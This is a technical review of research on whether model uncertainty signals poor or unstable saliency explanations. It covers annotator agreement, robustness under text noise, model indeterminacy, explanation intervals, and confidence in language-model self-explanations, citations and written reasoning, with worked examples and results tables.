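The annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level, was 0.25 for the guessed labels, 0.13 for how sure the annotators were of their guesses, and 0.16 for how well the highlights fitted the label. If both labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.25 means that two annotators gave the same answer about 62% of the time. The kappas for the sureness and fit ratings probably exaggerate the disagreement, because Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5.

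Such disagreement adds random error to any measure of plausibility that relies on a few annotators. This error can hide a real correlation with uncertainty, though it can't create one. If half the variation in the plausibility scores were annotation error, a true correlation of −0.30 would appear as about −0.21, too weak to be significant with the 57 or so film-review sentences in the 2024 study.

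## Uncertainty and saliency robustness as signs of an unstable prediction

Human rationales are expensive to collect and annotators often disagree about them, so a warning sign that needs no annotation would be useful. Marjanović and colleagues suggest making a small change to the text and checking whether the saliency map stays the same. They argue that a large change in the map can indicate an unstable model even when the model's uncertainty is too low.

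A prediction is locally unstable if a small change to the input, such as a typo, changes the predicted label or its explanation.

### Why uncertainty can miss an unstable prediction

Entropy describes the model's output for one exact input, so it doesn't show how the model would treat a slightly different one. Take two invented classifiers and let $x$ be the size of a change to the input. The logit gap in favour of "positive" is $3\tanh(20(0.1-x))$ for the first and $3\tanh(2(1-x))$ for the second, which gives these probabilities of "positive":

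| Size of the change | Steep classifier | Gentle classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

Both classifiers have an entropy of 0.21 nats on the original input. The steep one switches labels once the input changes by more than 0.10, while the gentle one keeps its label until the change reaches 1.

Monte Carlo dropout varies the model's parameters but not the input. Suppose two dropout passes of the steep classifier move the crossing point from 0.10, one to 0.08 and the other to 0.12. On the original input, the passes give 0.94 and 0.95, so their mutual information is almost zero. They disagree only near the crossing point. When the input changes by 0.10, they give 0.24 and 0.76, and the mutual information is 0.14 nats. Dropout would detect the instability at the original input only if some passes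 moved the crossing point close to that input.

High confidence does offer some protection. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a limit on how little the logits can move when a label flips. Let $z$ be the original logits and $d$ the change in them. If the prediction flips from label $k$ to label $j$, then $z_j + d_j$ is at least $z_k + d_k$, and therefore

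$$z_k - z_j \le d_j - d_k \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert d \rVert$$

With two labels and a confidence of 0.95, the gap between the logits is 2.94, so they have to move a Euclidean distance of at least 2.08 to change the prediction. At a confidence of 0.60, a distance of 0.29 is enough. Confidence therefore already gives some information about stability, but it does not identify cases where a small edit moves the logits unusually far, as in the steep classifier.

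An explanation can also change while the label stays the same. In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) give the example of a positive text whose explanation ranks the words "love", "classical", "I", "music". After a perturbation, the label is still positive, but the order is "classical", "music", "love", "I". They compare rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of word pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Here three pairs keep their order and three swap, so tau is 0, the value expected for unrelated rankings.

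### How stable the saliency maps were under light noise

Marjanović and colleagues define saliency robustness as the average Pearson correlation between the map of the clean text and the map of the same text with 5% noise. The ranking of the saliency methods depended on the model:

| Model | Most robust method | Noise that changed the maps most |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | l33t |
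| RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients | unknown-word token, l33t |
| ELECTRA | Integrated Gradients | mask |
| GPT-2 | SmoothGrad | unknown-word token, l33t |
| OPT | SmoothGrad | l33t, then unknown-word token and mask |

Guided Backpropagation was usually the least robust method, except on OPT, where its maps were surprisingly stable. OPT is also the model with the unexplained duplicate correlations, so extra caution is needed with its results. At 50% noise the patterns were similar but robustness was lower overall, although SmoothGrad stayed stable on GPT-2 and OPT, as did Guided Backpropagation on OPT.

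The noise types that changed the saliency maps the most also tended to reduce accuracy the most. With Integrated Gradients, InputXGradient and Guided Backpropagation, l33t spelling changed the maps more than synonyms did. The maps were also less robust on HateXplain, where the models were least accurate.

Text length may explain part of the HateXplain result. Texts with fewer than 20 words stay unchanged at the 5% noise level, so their two saliency maps should be nearly identical. If 60% of texts were that short and the rest had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be 0.8. HateXplain posts average over 23 words, so the noise probably changed a larger share of them than of the film reviews. Leaving unchanged texts out of the average would show whether the difference is real.

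A high Pearson correlation also doesn't mean that the ranking of the words is stable. Suppose four words score 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 before a perturbation, and 0.90, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 after it. The Pearson correlation is above 0.99 because the first word dominates both maps. But if a person had marked the first two words, average precision would fall from 1 to 0.75. A map can therefore count as robust even though its plausibility has changed noticeably.

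### Low robustness as a warning of overconfidence

Marjanović and colleagues have in mind cases such as BERT on film reviews in l33t spelling, where accuracy fell without a matching rise in uncertainty. The saliency maps did change, so someone without the correct labels could have seen from them that something was wrong.

Their evidence compares averages for the seven types of noise. It doesn't show that, among texts with the same type of noise, those with unstable maps are the ones the model gets wrong. An invented example shows the difference:

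| Noise | Accuracy | Mean robustness, correct predictions | Mean robustness, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| l33t | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy and robustness fall together across the rows, but within each row, robustness does not show which predictions are wrong. It shows only the type of noise, which readers can see in the text.

The measure also requires two versions of a text. A user has only one and would have to add noise to it to see whether the saliency map changes. That tests whether the prediction is stable under noise rather than whether it is correct. A correct prediction may depend on one word and change when noise alters that word. A model that relies on a bad reason, such as an actor's name, can still give a stable map if the noise leaves the name unchanged.

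A direct test would take predictions with, say, more than 90% confidence, lightly damage each text several times, and check how much the saliency map changes. If the proposal is right, errors should be more common among the texts with the least stable maps. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* comes close to this test, but it measures how often the predicted label stays the same, rather than how stable the saliency map is. Among high-confidence predictions, this measure was close to chance at identifying correct ones. Consistency checks did help on natural images with noise-type corruptions, where the gain grew with overconfidence, and on adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the model. The paper recommends such checks only where confidence is known to be corrupted.

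This result gives the proposal limited support. The model's confidence could plausibly be unreliable on the l33t reviews, but the result suggests that a stability check may add little for ordinary text. Checking saliency maps for changes could still work better than checking labels, because a map can change before the label does. Marjanović and colleagues did not test this for individual predictions.

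SmoothGrad's maps for GPT-2 and OPT are stable but implausible, so stability can't replace plausibility. Marjanović and colleagues note that the method is robust to noise in general but doesn't reveal specific patterns of model instability. A method that always gave the first word the highest score would be perfectly stable but useless.

### Separating the model from the saliency method

If a saliency map changes, either the model or the saliency method may be responsible. The change would be a warning about the prediction only if the model were responsible. Tang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by adding noise to the model's output probabilities instead of the text. Because the model processes the same text as before, any change in the explanation must come from the method.

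Tang and colleagues tested LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, using four text datasets that included SST-2. They added noise to the probabilities and, for comparison, to the word embeddings, choosing the two amounts so that accuracy was similar at each level. The word rankings changed more as the noise in the embeddings increased, but noise in the probabilities changed neither the rankings nor the top five words. They conclude that the model is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

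The lack of any change may follow from their formula, however. It gives the noise one value per label. With two labels and noise values of $a$ and $b$, the probability of the predicted label becomes

$$\tilde{P} = \frac{P + a}{1 + a + b}$$

A Shapley value averages differences between pairs of outputs. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every shortened version of the text, $a$ cancels in each difference and every word's score is divided by the same number, so the ranking can't change as long as that number is positive. The same holds for LIME if its linear model includes an intercept. If Tang and colleagues instead drew new noise for every shortened version, its standard deviation of up to 1 would have swamped probabilities between 0 and 1, and the unchanged rankings would be very hard to explain.

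They also tested LIME's stability separately by simulating the system of equations it solves and calculating the system's condition number, which indicates how much an error in the inputs can grow in the solution. For texts of 20 words and 200 samples, the condition number was below 7 in all 500 simulations, and they treat anything below 30 as stable. An error of 1% in the probabilities could then change the word scores by roughly 7% at most, enough to reorder words with similar scores but not to change the overall pattern. However, the simulations only cover texts of up to 40 words. The IMDB reviews in the main experiment average 268 words, and 200 samples can't determine that many word scores without further assumptions.

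The gradient-based methods, which Tang and colleagues did not test, may still be partly responsible for low saliency robustness. The 2024 noise study suggests that they are. It applied four methods to the same models and texts with the same noise, and their robustness differed, so the model alone can't account for the difference.

The most stable method isn't necessarily the best one. According to *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021), a change in the scores may correctly show that the model's reasoning has changed. An identical label is weak evidence that the reasoning is the same, because a classifier reduces a complicated calculation to a few possible labels. If the reasoning has changed, a faithful map should change too, so a map that stays the same would conceal the instability.

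Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that existing robustness measures largely ignore differences in the model's outputs. They propose a new definition of similar inputs and a metric meant to expose weaknesses in the saliency method rather than the network. A warning about predictions instead needs a measure that responds to the network rather than the method. As a rough check, a user could compare several methods on the same perturbed text. If all their maps changed, that would suggest the model is the cause, although gradient methods share enough of their calculation to fail together.

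### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Retraining a model can also change its explanation for the same input. In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), Brunet, Anderson and Zemel tested whether epistemic uncertainty reveals this. Their models used tables of data about credit and insurance customers, not text, to predict missed credit card payments, serious payment delinquency and insurance claims.

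For each dataset, they trained 100 copies of the best model that differed only in the random seed. They also took the best 36 of 1,224 models of various kinds and settings. They then calculated Shapley values for 1,000 customers and compared every pair of models within each set. The table shows how often two models gave different explanations, using a sample of training data as the reference for the Shapley values:

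| Dataset | Top three features differ, seed only (%) | Top three features differ, best 36 models (%) | A top-five feature changes sign, seed only (%) | A top-five feature changes sign, best 36 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 51.1 | 79.4 | 9.3 | 54.9 |
| Delinquency | 35.6 | 59.9 | 10.4 | 29.0 |
| Insurance | 43.4 | 76.6 | 0.6 | 23.6 |

The first two columns of percentages use a strict test, in which two models count as disagreeing even if only their third and fourth features swap places. A change of sign is more serious, because one model's explanation would show a customer that a feature raised their predicted risk, while an equally good model's explanation would show that it lowered it.

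Brunet and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information across the models in a set and correlated it with how well the models' top five features and their signs agreed. The correlation was weak on the credit card and insurance data, where Spearman's ρ ranged from −0.17 to 0.23 across their setups. On the delinquency data it ranged from −0.34 to −0.58, so explanations agreed less when the models' predictions were more uncertain. Epistemic uncertainty was therefore informative on one of the three datasets, but a user could not have determined which one from the method alone.

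A small example shows how explanations can differ without any uncertainty. Suppose "artful" and "intelligent" almost always appear together in the training reviews. Three linear classifiers might give them these weights:

| Classifier | "artful" | "intelligent" | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 3 | 0.95 |

For a review that contains both words, the predictions are identical, so mutual information is zero. But "artful" ranks first in A and C, while "intelligent" ranks first in B and is evidence against the positive label in C. Brunet and colleagues prove for a class of linear models that strongly correlated features make such contradictions more likely. They also note that a model's output, its slope and the position of its decision boundary can vary independently. Mutual information measures disagreement in the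 output, while saliency methods depend on the shape of the function around the input.

High mutual information is a little more informative than low mutual information. Shapley values must add up to the change in the output, so models that give different outputs usually also give some features different values. They may still rank the same features highest.

### Explanation intervals that narrow with more data

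There is also evidence that uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about its explanations have a common cause. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, calculate an interval for each feature's importance, designed to contain the importance that the best possible model would assign to it. They developed three versions. The conformal version works as follows:

1. Draw a model at random from a prior distribution, which describes the models considered likely before seeing the labels.
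2. Use it to create artificial labels for the real inputs, and train a new model on them.
3. Compare the explanation of the new model with that of the model that created the labels.
4. Repeat this many times, and make the interval wide enough to cover the difference in about 95% of the cases.

The Bayesian version draws models from the distribution that remains after seeing the data. The frequentist version includes every model whose error is close enough to the lowest one. Marx and colleagues tested all three on artificial data with 100 examples and three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99:

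| Method | Intervals that contain the true importance (%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the model many times | 51 | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100 | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95 | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96 | 1.05 |

Just refitting the model gave intervals that missed the true importance about half the time. But the better intervals depend on the prior. When the prior had the wrong average, coverage fell to 75% for the Bayesian intervals and rose slightly too high, to 99%, for the conformal ones.

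Marx and colleagues then trained networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The intervals for each pixel's importance narrowed as the training set grew, and their width was negligible at 10,000 images. More data also reduces epistemic uncertainty, so this uncertainty and the width of the intervals should fall together. This supports the idea that a model with too little training data will have both uncertain predictions and uncertain explanations.

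However, the experiment compares training sets rather than inputs, so it doesn't show whether the inputs with the most uncertain predictions also have the widest intervals. A user would need to know this to judge a single highlight. The intervals also describe the best possible model, so they don't directly explain why the deployed one labelled a post as hateful. If an actor's name predicts favourable reviews in the data, the interval around its high importance will narrow as the dataset grows, although few people would accept the name as a reason. Marx and colleagues used artificial data, images and tables, but no text.

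### Rejecting explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) turns the common-cause idea into a rule for choosing what explanation to show. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds the explanation and tells the user that the model lacks training for this input. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it gives a counterfactual explanation, which shows a similar case with a different label. If both are low, it shows the most important features.

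They argue that an explanation describes what the model has learned, which has little relevance in a region with hardly any training data. In a region with plenty of data but mixed labels, the model has enough to learn from, but small changes may alter its predictions, so feature scores are less stable. A counterfactual works better there because a case with another label is always close by.

Zhu and colleagues tested the stability of feature scores on ten tables of data with between 150 and 596 examples each. The classifier predicted the most common label among the seven nearest training examples, and SHAP supplied the feature scores $\phi$. For each input, they measured the largest change in the scores relative to the change in the input, using random points $x'$ within a distance of 0.1:

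$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

A high $L$ means unstable scores. Zhu and colleagues correlated it with three measures of aleatoric uncertainty, first on all the test data and then after removing the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty. These are the averages over the ten datasets:

| Measure of aleatoric uncertainty | All inputs | After removing 30% |
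|---|---|---|
| Based on nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Based on distance to the centre of each class | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Average entropy in a random forest | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Of the 30 correlations on all inputs, 27 are positive, so feature scores were usually less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was higher. This is the best evidence among these studies that uncertainty can identify unstable explanations for individual inputs. But removing inputs with high epistemic uncertainty clearly helped only with the first measure. It lowered the average correlation for the random forest, which uses the same decomposition into average entropy and mutual information as Monte Carlo dropout.

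The uncertainty measures and the SHAP scores also came from different models. For example, the random forest provided uncertainty measures for the nearest-neighbour classifier's predictions. The correlations are therefore better evidence of which regions of the data are difficult than of whether a classifier's own uncertainty indicates when its explanations are unstable.

There is much less evidence for the rejection rule itself. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with the single most uncertain input in each of two datasets. One is a glass sample that lies far from the training data on the two features SHAP ranked highest, and the other is a digit image whose counterfactual makes no sense. They deliberately trained the network on only 2,000 images so that it would make enough uncertain predictions. Both explanations look worth rejecting, but two extreme cases don't show that rejected explanations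 are worse on average than accepted ones, or where to set the threshold.

The rule is also designed for stability, which doesn't guarantee plausibility. Zhu and colleagues did not test the rule on text. In the 2024 noise study, withholding highlights when dropout uncertainty was high would have tended to discard the more plausible ones on clean tweets and hate-speech posts.

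## Large language models: confidence in an answer and the evidence given for it

The classifiers in the earlier experiments chose from a fixed set of labels, and a separate saliency method scored the words. A large language model can do both jobs given a suitable prompt. Asked about the review of "an artful intelligent film", it might label the review positive, state its confidence as 90%, and give "artful" and "film" as its reasons.

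A model's confidence in the answer "positive" can mean either the probability it assigned to that word as it wrote the answer or the confidence it states, such as 90%. The explanation has its own probability, because the model could have listed other words as reasons. The model may give the label a high probability while spreading probability across many possible lists of reasons.

Researchers have asked models to mark words, cite evidence such as table cells, and write out their reasoning. Only marked words can be compared with a human rationale word by word, so only they can be used to measure plausibility as defined here. Results on citations and written reasoning are at best indirect evidence of plausibility.

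### Token probabilities and stated numbers

The two kinds of confidence can differ a lot in the same model. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) asked Gemma4, an 8-billion-parameter model, the same kinds of questions in two ways. In the first, the model answered with a single letter, and Delaunay recorded the probability of each letter. In the second, the model wrote its choice and a probability for each option. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over ten bands of confidence.

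| Task | Accuracy, letter | Calibration error, letter | Accuracy, written numbers | Calibration error, written numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.687 | 0.286 | 0.853 | 0.045 |
| HANS | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.540 | 0.378 |
| Emergency triage | 0.997 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.136 |

HANS consists of sentence pairs that share many words even when one doesn't entail the other, and the triage task uses invented patient notes. The written numbers were better calibrated on e-SNLI, while the letter probabilities were better calibrated on HANS and the triage task. Delaunay attributes the poor letter results on e-SNLI to a preference for certain letters, and temperature scaling cut the calibration error of those results to 0.053. The written-number tests used half as many texts (150 per task), but the gaps in calibration are too large for that to matter much.

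A correlation between uncertainty and plausibility could therefore hold for one kind of confidence but not the other. The model's answers also changed with the format, so the set of correct predictions would differ.

### Words that a model marks as its reasons

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle asked four models to classify texts and mark the words that supported the label. The models were Gemma3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The texts were film reviews from SST-2, news articles that might describe forced labour, and Wikipedia passages that might support or refute a claim about the climate.

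A list of marked words has no ranking, so average precision doesn't apply. Brandl and Eberle used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a person marks "artful" and "intelligent" in the thirteen-word review, and the model marks "artful" and "film". They agree on 11 of the 13 words, a rate of 0.85. Chance would give 0.74, so kappa is 0.41. Correcting for chance in each text separately removes much of the advantage that long rationales have in average precision.

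| Task | Model performance (macro F1) | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| English film reviews | 0.98–1.00 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.65–0.76 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.60–0.79 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: abusive conditions | 0.37–0.60 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.25–0.57 | 0.12–0.17 |
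| Climate evidence | 0.40–0.54 | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement was lower on the tasks where the models did worse. If the models were also less certain on those tasks, this would fit the expected link between uncertainty and poor highlights. But the tasks also differ in other ways. The news articles average 945 tokens and the film reviews 21. Words such as "hours" and "sexual" point to overtime and violence, whereas a worker's vulnerability may be only implied. People found the climate passages hard as well, and agreement among the three annotators averaged only 0.36.

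The pattern also does not hold across models. Gemma3 had the lowest average performance on forced labour, yet the words it highlighted were among the closest matches to those highlighted by humans.

Brandl and Eberle did not break down agreement scores by the models' confidence. The scores are averages over correctly classified texts, and for reviews and news articles the models had to mark words only if they had given the right label. We therefore can't tell whether the marked words matched human choices less well when the models were uncertain, or how well they matched when the models were wrong.

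To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words and measured how far the models' probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. For the first 10% or so of masked tokens, the words the models had marked were at least as faithful as the words people had marked, and more faithful than those ranked highest by InputXGradient or layer-wise relevance propagation. Part of this advantage over the saliency methods comes from the order of masking. For marked words, Brandl and Eberle searched for the order that lowered the probability fastest, but for the saliency methods they followed each method's own ranking. When the models' marked words were masked in random order, the probability fell less.

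The saliency methods also often gave their highest scores to parts of the prompt unrelated to the topic, such as the marker that opens the text. Annotators could not have marked these tokens, so a prompted model's plausibility score depends on whether researchers remove them from the ranking.

### Decision models that return only probabilities

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of a group of decision models called "System 1" after Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. A user sends a text and a question with a fixed list of options, and the model returns a probability for each option without generating any text. Other companies published similar models within weeks. Delaunay tested five of them, all adapted from the Qwen3.5 language models: Tev1 with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, Nimble and Clef-Flash with 9 billion, and Clef with 27 billion.

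These models can't explain themselves, so any highlighting has to come from a saliency method, as it did for BERT. They also return a number called "confidence", which on the four smaller models turned out to be entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$c = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln K}$$

For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, $c$ is 0.63. Clef-27B uses a different formula, which gives 0.84 for the same probabilities. Neither number is the chance that the answer is right.

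The rescaled entropy can also mislead when two options mean nearly the same thing. HANS has only two labels, so Delaunay added the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction" together. A model that gives 0.02 to "entailment" and 0.49 to each of the others puts 98% probability on no entailment, but its confidence value is only 0.29. This may be why, for the smallest model, the confidence value separated right from wrong answers on HANS less well than the top probability did (0.589 against 0.677, where 0.5 is chance). On e-SNLI the two were almost equal.

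Delaunay then changed the texts in ways that should not affect the correct label. These are the results for the smallest model:

| Change | e-SNLI, accuracy | e-SNLI, calibration error | HANS, accuracy | HANS, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in 5% of content words | −0.020 | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Typos in 10% | −0.067 | +0.008 | −0.027 | +0.060 |
| Typos in 20% | −0.100 | +0.030 | −0.133 | +0.069 |
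| An added irrelevant sentence | −0.020 | +0.008 | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| Lower case, no punctuation | −0.007 | +0.023 | −0.007 | −0.009 |

When typos were added to e-SNLI, calibration error rose much less than accuracy fell, which suggests that the model also became less confident. In the much smaller models of the 2024 study, uncertainty usually rose with noise too, but more slowly than accuracy fell. Larger decision models were less affected by typos. When 20% of the content words had typos, the smallest model changed 17% of its e-SNLI answers, compared with 8.3% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Tev1 and 5.0% for Nimble.

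Unaltered HANS pairs caused more problems than any typo. The smallest model was right on 66% of them with an average confidence of 88%, mostly because it treated shared word sequences as evidence of entailment, a reason no person would accept. The models with at least 4 billion parameters got between 89% and 94% right, with calibration errors of 0.03 to 0.09, so this shortcut rarely misled them.

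Confidence also depended on what else the user asked. When a request combined a multiple-choice question with a true-or-false question about the same text, the smallest model changed 11.7% of its true-or-false answers. The 4-billion-parameter version of Tev1 changed only about 0.1%, but Clef-27B changed 16.9% on a smaller set of texts. Adding an unrelated question had little effect on the models Delaunay tested this way. A study that collects answers and explanations in one request could therefore measure a different confidence from one that asks for the answer alone.

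### Overlap with human rationales in e-SNLI

Delaunay compared saliency maps with human rationales for the smallest decision model. The score is the share of the map's top $g$ words that at least two of the three annotators had highlighted, where $g$ is the total number of such words in the text.

| Saliency method | Multiple-choice question | True-or-false question |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.583 |
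| LIME | 0.575 | 0.548 |
| Shapley values, from probabilities | 0.565 | 0.527 |
| Shapley values, from log-odds | 0.565 | 0.549 |
| Random ranking | 0.216 | 0.221 |

All four methods did far better than chance. The differences between them were small, and the saliency tests covered only 100 inputs, so leave-one-out's lead may not be real. Leave-one-out was also the least faithful of the four by the usual test. On the e-SNLI multiple-choice question, removing its top-ranked words lowered the model's probability by 0.59 on average, compared with about 0.66 for the others.

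The scores cover only correct predictions, and Delaunay did not split them by confidence. They show that a modern decision model's highlights can be fairly plausible on average, but they don't show whether uncertainty identifies the texts where the highlights are poor.

Another experiment suggests that the choice of saliency method could distort any such correlation. Delaunay told the models to classify a routine patient note as needing immediate care if it contained a code word such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When a note contained two code words, either of which was enough, deleting one left the probability between 0.97 and 0.999. Leave-one-out found 71% of the code words in these notes, and 64% when there were three. Shapley values found all of them, because they also measure the effect of removing several words at once.

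Leave-one-out can therefore fail on the texts where redundant evidence makes a model most confident. If a dataset had many such texts, confident predictions would get worse highlights, and uncertainty would correlate positively with plausibility even if the model had relied on sensible words. Using log-odds instead of probabilities wouldn't help, because log-odds always rise with probability, so the ranking of the words would stay the same.

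### Cited cells in tables

The right evidence is usually less a matter of opinion in a table than in a film review. *VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gave models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked which cells supported that answer. Annotators had already recorded the relevant cells. The main comparison covers the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, Gemma3, Molmo2 and InternVL3.5, with 200 tables in each of three formats: Markdown (plain text laid out in columns), JSON (nested text) and images.

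Because the models received the answer, their confidence here concerns the citation. Internal confidence is the probability of the cited cell's label, such as "B3", as a share of the total for all cells. For stated confidence, a second prompt showed the model the chosen cells and asked how certain it was that they were right, on a six-point scale. These are averages over the four models and three styles of prompt:

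| Format | Questions answered correctly (%) | Cells cited correctly (%) | Internal confidence (%) | Stated confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 55.1 | 25.6 | 73.9 | 65.3 |
| JSON | 55.2 | 0.9 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| Image | 48.7 | 33.9 | 71.2 | 81.3 |

The question-answering figures come from a separate test. The models were overconfident about their citations. In the most extreme case, Gemma3 cited the right cells in 0.6% of JSON tables after seeing a worked example, while stating 100% confidence. Many of the wrong citations were near misses. In Markdown tables, the models found the right row 72% of the time but the right column 30% of the time.

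Alqurnawi and colleagues conclude that confidence has no consistent or strong correlation with correct citation. Their alignment score is not a correlation, though. With $c_i$ for the confidence in a citation and $a_i$ for its accuracy, it is

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_i)^2$$

The averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62 across formats and both kinds of confidence. A model that always reported 50% would score at least 0.75, so these are poor results. But the score mostly reflects whether confidence is too high overall. For example, a model that is 90% confident in every right citation and 80% confident in every wrong one separates them perfectly, but it scores only 0.52 if a quarter of the citations are right.

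A model can also score well while citing badly. The highest score, 0.88, went to Molmo2 on JSON tables, where it cited the right cells 1% of the time and had an average internal confidence of 28%. It scored well because it was nearly always wrong and not very confident, so the score doesn't show whether it can tell good citations from bad ones. The experiment is strong evidence that users shouldn't take these confidence values at face value, but it doesn't show whether the least confident citations are the worst.

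### Written reasons and stated confidence

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) is an early study of confidence in explanations. It tested InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all since superseded, on arithmetic and common-sense questions. The models either scored the importance of each word in the question or wrote out their reasoning step by step, and in both cases stated how confident they were in the explanation.

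Stated confidence was usually very high, and Tanneru and colleagues judged it unreliable. In one example that shows why, a model is told that Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and asked how many Steven has. It correctly answers 28. Its explanation, given with 100% confidence, scores "Jake" at 20%, "Steven" at 20% and "peaches" at 60%, but gives no weight to either number or to "fewer", the words a person would need to solve the problem.

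They also estimated confidence from how consistent the explanations were. They reworded the question several times, or had the model answer it repeatedly with some randomness, and measured how well the new explanations agreed with the original. For word scores, agreement was the share of top words that kept the same rank. For written reasoning, another model checked whether each step had a counterpart in the other explanation. More consistent explanations tended to accompany correct answers and to be more faithful.

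For word scores, part of the link with faithfulness may come from how faithfulness was measured. The faithfulness test replaced the important words with synonyms and checked whether the new explanation gave the synonyms the same ranks. The consistency test is similar, since it also rewords the question and compares ranks. A model that always gave its highest scores to the first three nouns could do well on both tests, regardless of what it had used to find the answer. Neither test involves words marked by people.

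### Training confidence to match the written reasons

In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model confident only when its written reasons support its answer. In one example, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is a swallow. Before CoRA training, the model chose it with almost complete confidence, but its reasoning included the claim that bats lay eggs. After training, it connected the swallow to hatched offspring.

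For each response, CoRA needs two numbers between 0 and 1. Confidence $C$ is the probability of the chosen option's letter, measured after the model has written its reasoning. Support $Q$ is a rating by another language model, which checks eight criteria, such as whether the reasoning uses relevant evidence and leads to the chosen option. This judge doesn't know the correct answer. An alignment score $T$ combines the two numbers, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

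$$T = 0.6\,Q + 0.4\,C - 0.6\max(C-Q,0) - 0.4\max(Q-C,0)$$

The full reward, with $A = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, is

$$R = A(1 + 0.2\,T) - 0.2\,(1-A)\,C - 0.1\max(C-Q,0)$$

The model writes eight responses to each question, and reinforcement learning makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Some invented cases show what the reward favours:

| Answer | Confidence | Support | Reward |
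|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.19 |

Correctness affects the reward most by far. When a correct answer has weak reasons, lowering confidence to match them adds 0.05 to the reward, while improving the reasons adds 0.12. The training therefore encourages the model to give better-sounding reasons more than to lower its confidence.

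Xiong and colleagues trained three models on 200 questions from each of three datasets and tested them on 500 others. The datasets were MathQA (word problems), MedQA (medical examinations) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). The alignment error is the average distance between $C$ and $Q$ in percentage points. The table compares CoRA with the same kind of training when it rewards only correct answers, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge:

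| Model | MathQA, correctness only | MathQA, CoRA | MedQA, correctness only | MedQA, CoRA | OpenBookQA, correctness only | OpenBookQA, CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.55 | 1.65 | 5.79 | 5.08 | 4.59 | 3.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.28 | 9.53 | 22.31 | 20.29 | 9.46 | 5.65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.73 | 11.28 | 16.91 | 6.02 | 7.59 | 7.29 |

CoRA had lower error than correctness-only training in all nine comparisons, and the two methods' accuracy differed by no more than about three points. But with either of the other two judges, correctness-only training did better on MedQA for Ministral and Qwen2.5. The size of the error also depended on the judge. For Gemma 2 on MedQA after CoRA, it was 6.0 with Llama, 15.7 with Qwen 3 and 20.4 with GPT-OSS, the judge that supplied the ratings during training.

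That case also shows the limits of the objective, as confidence and support matched well because both were far too high. Gemma 2 answered only 55.6% of the MedQA questions correctly, but Llama rated the support for its answers at 94.5% on average. The alignment error was 6.0, so Gemma 2's average confidence must have been at least 88%.

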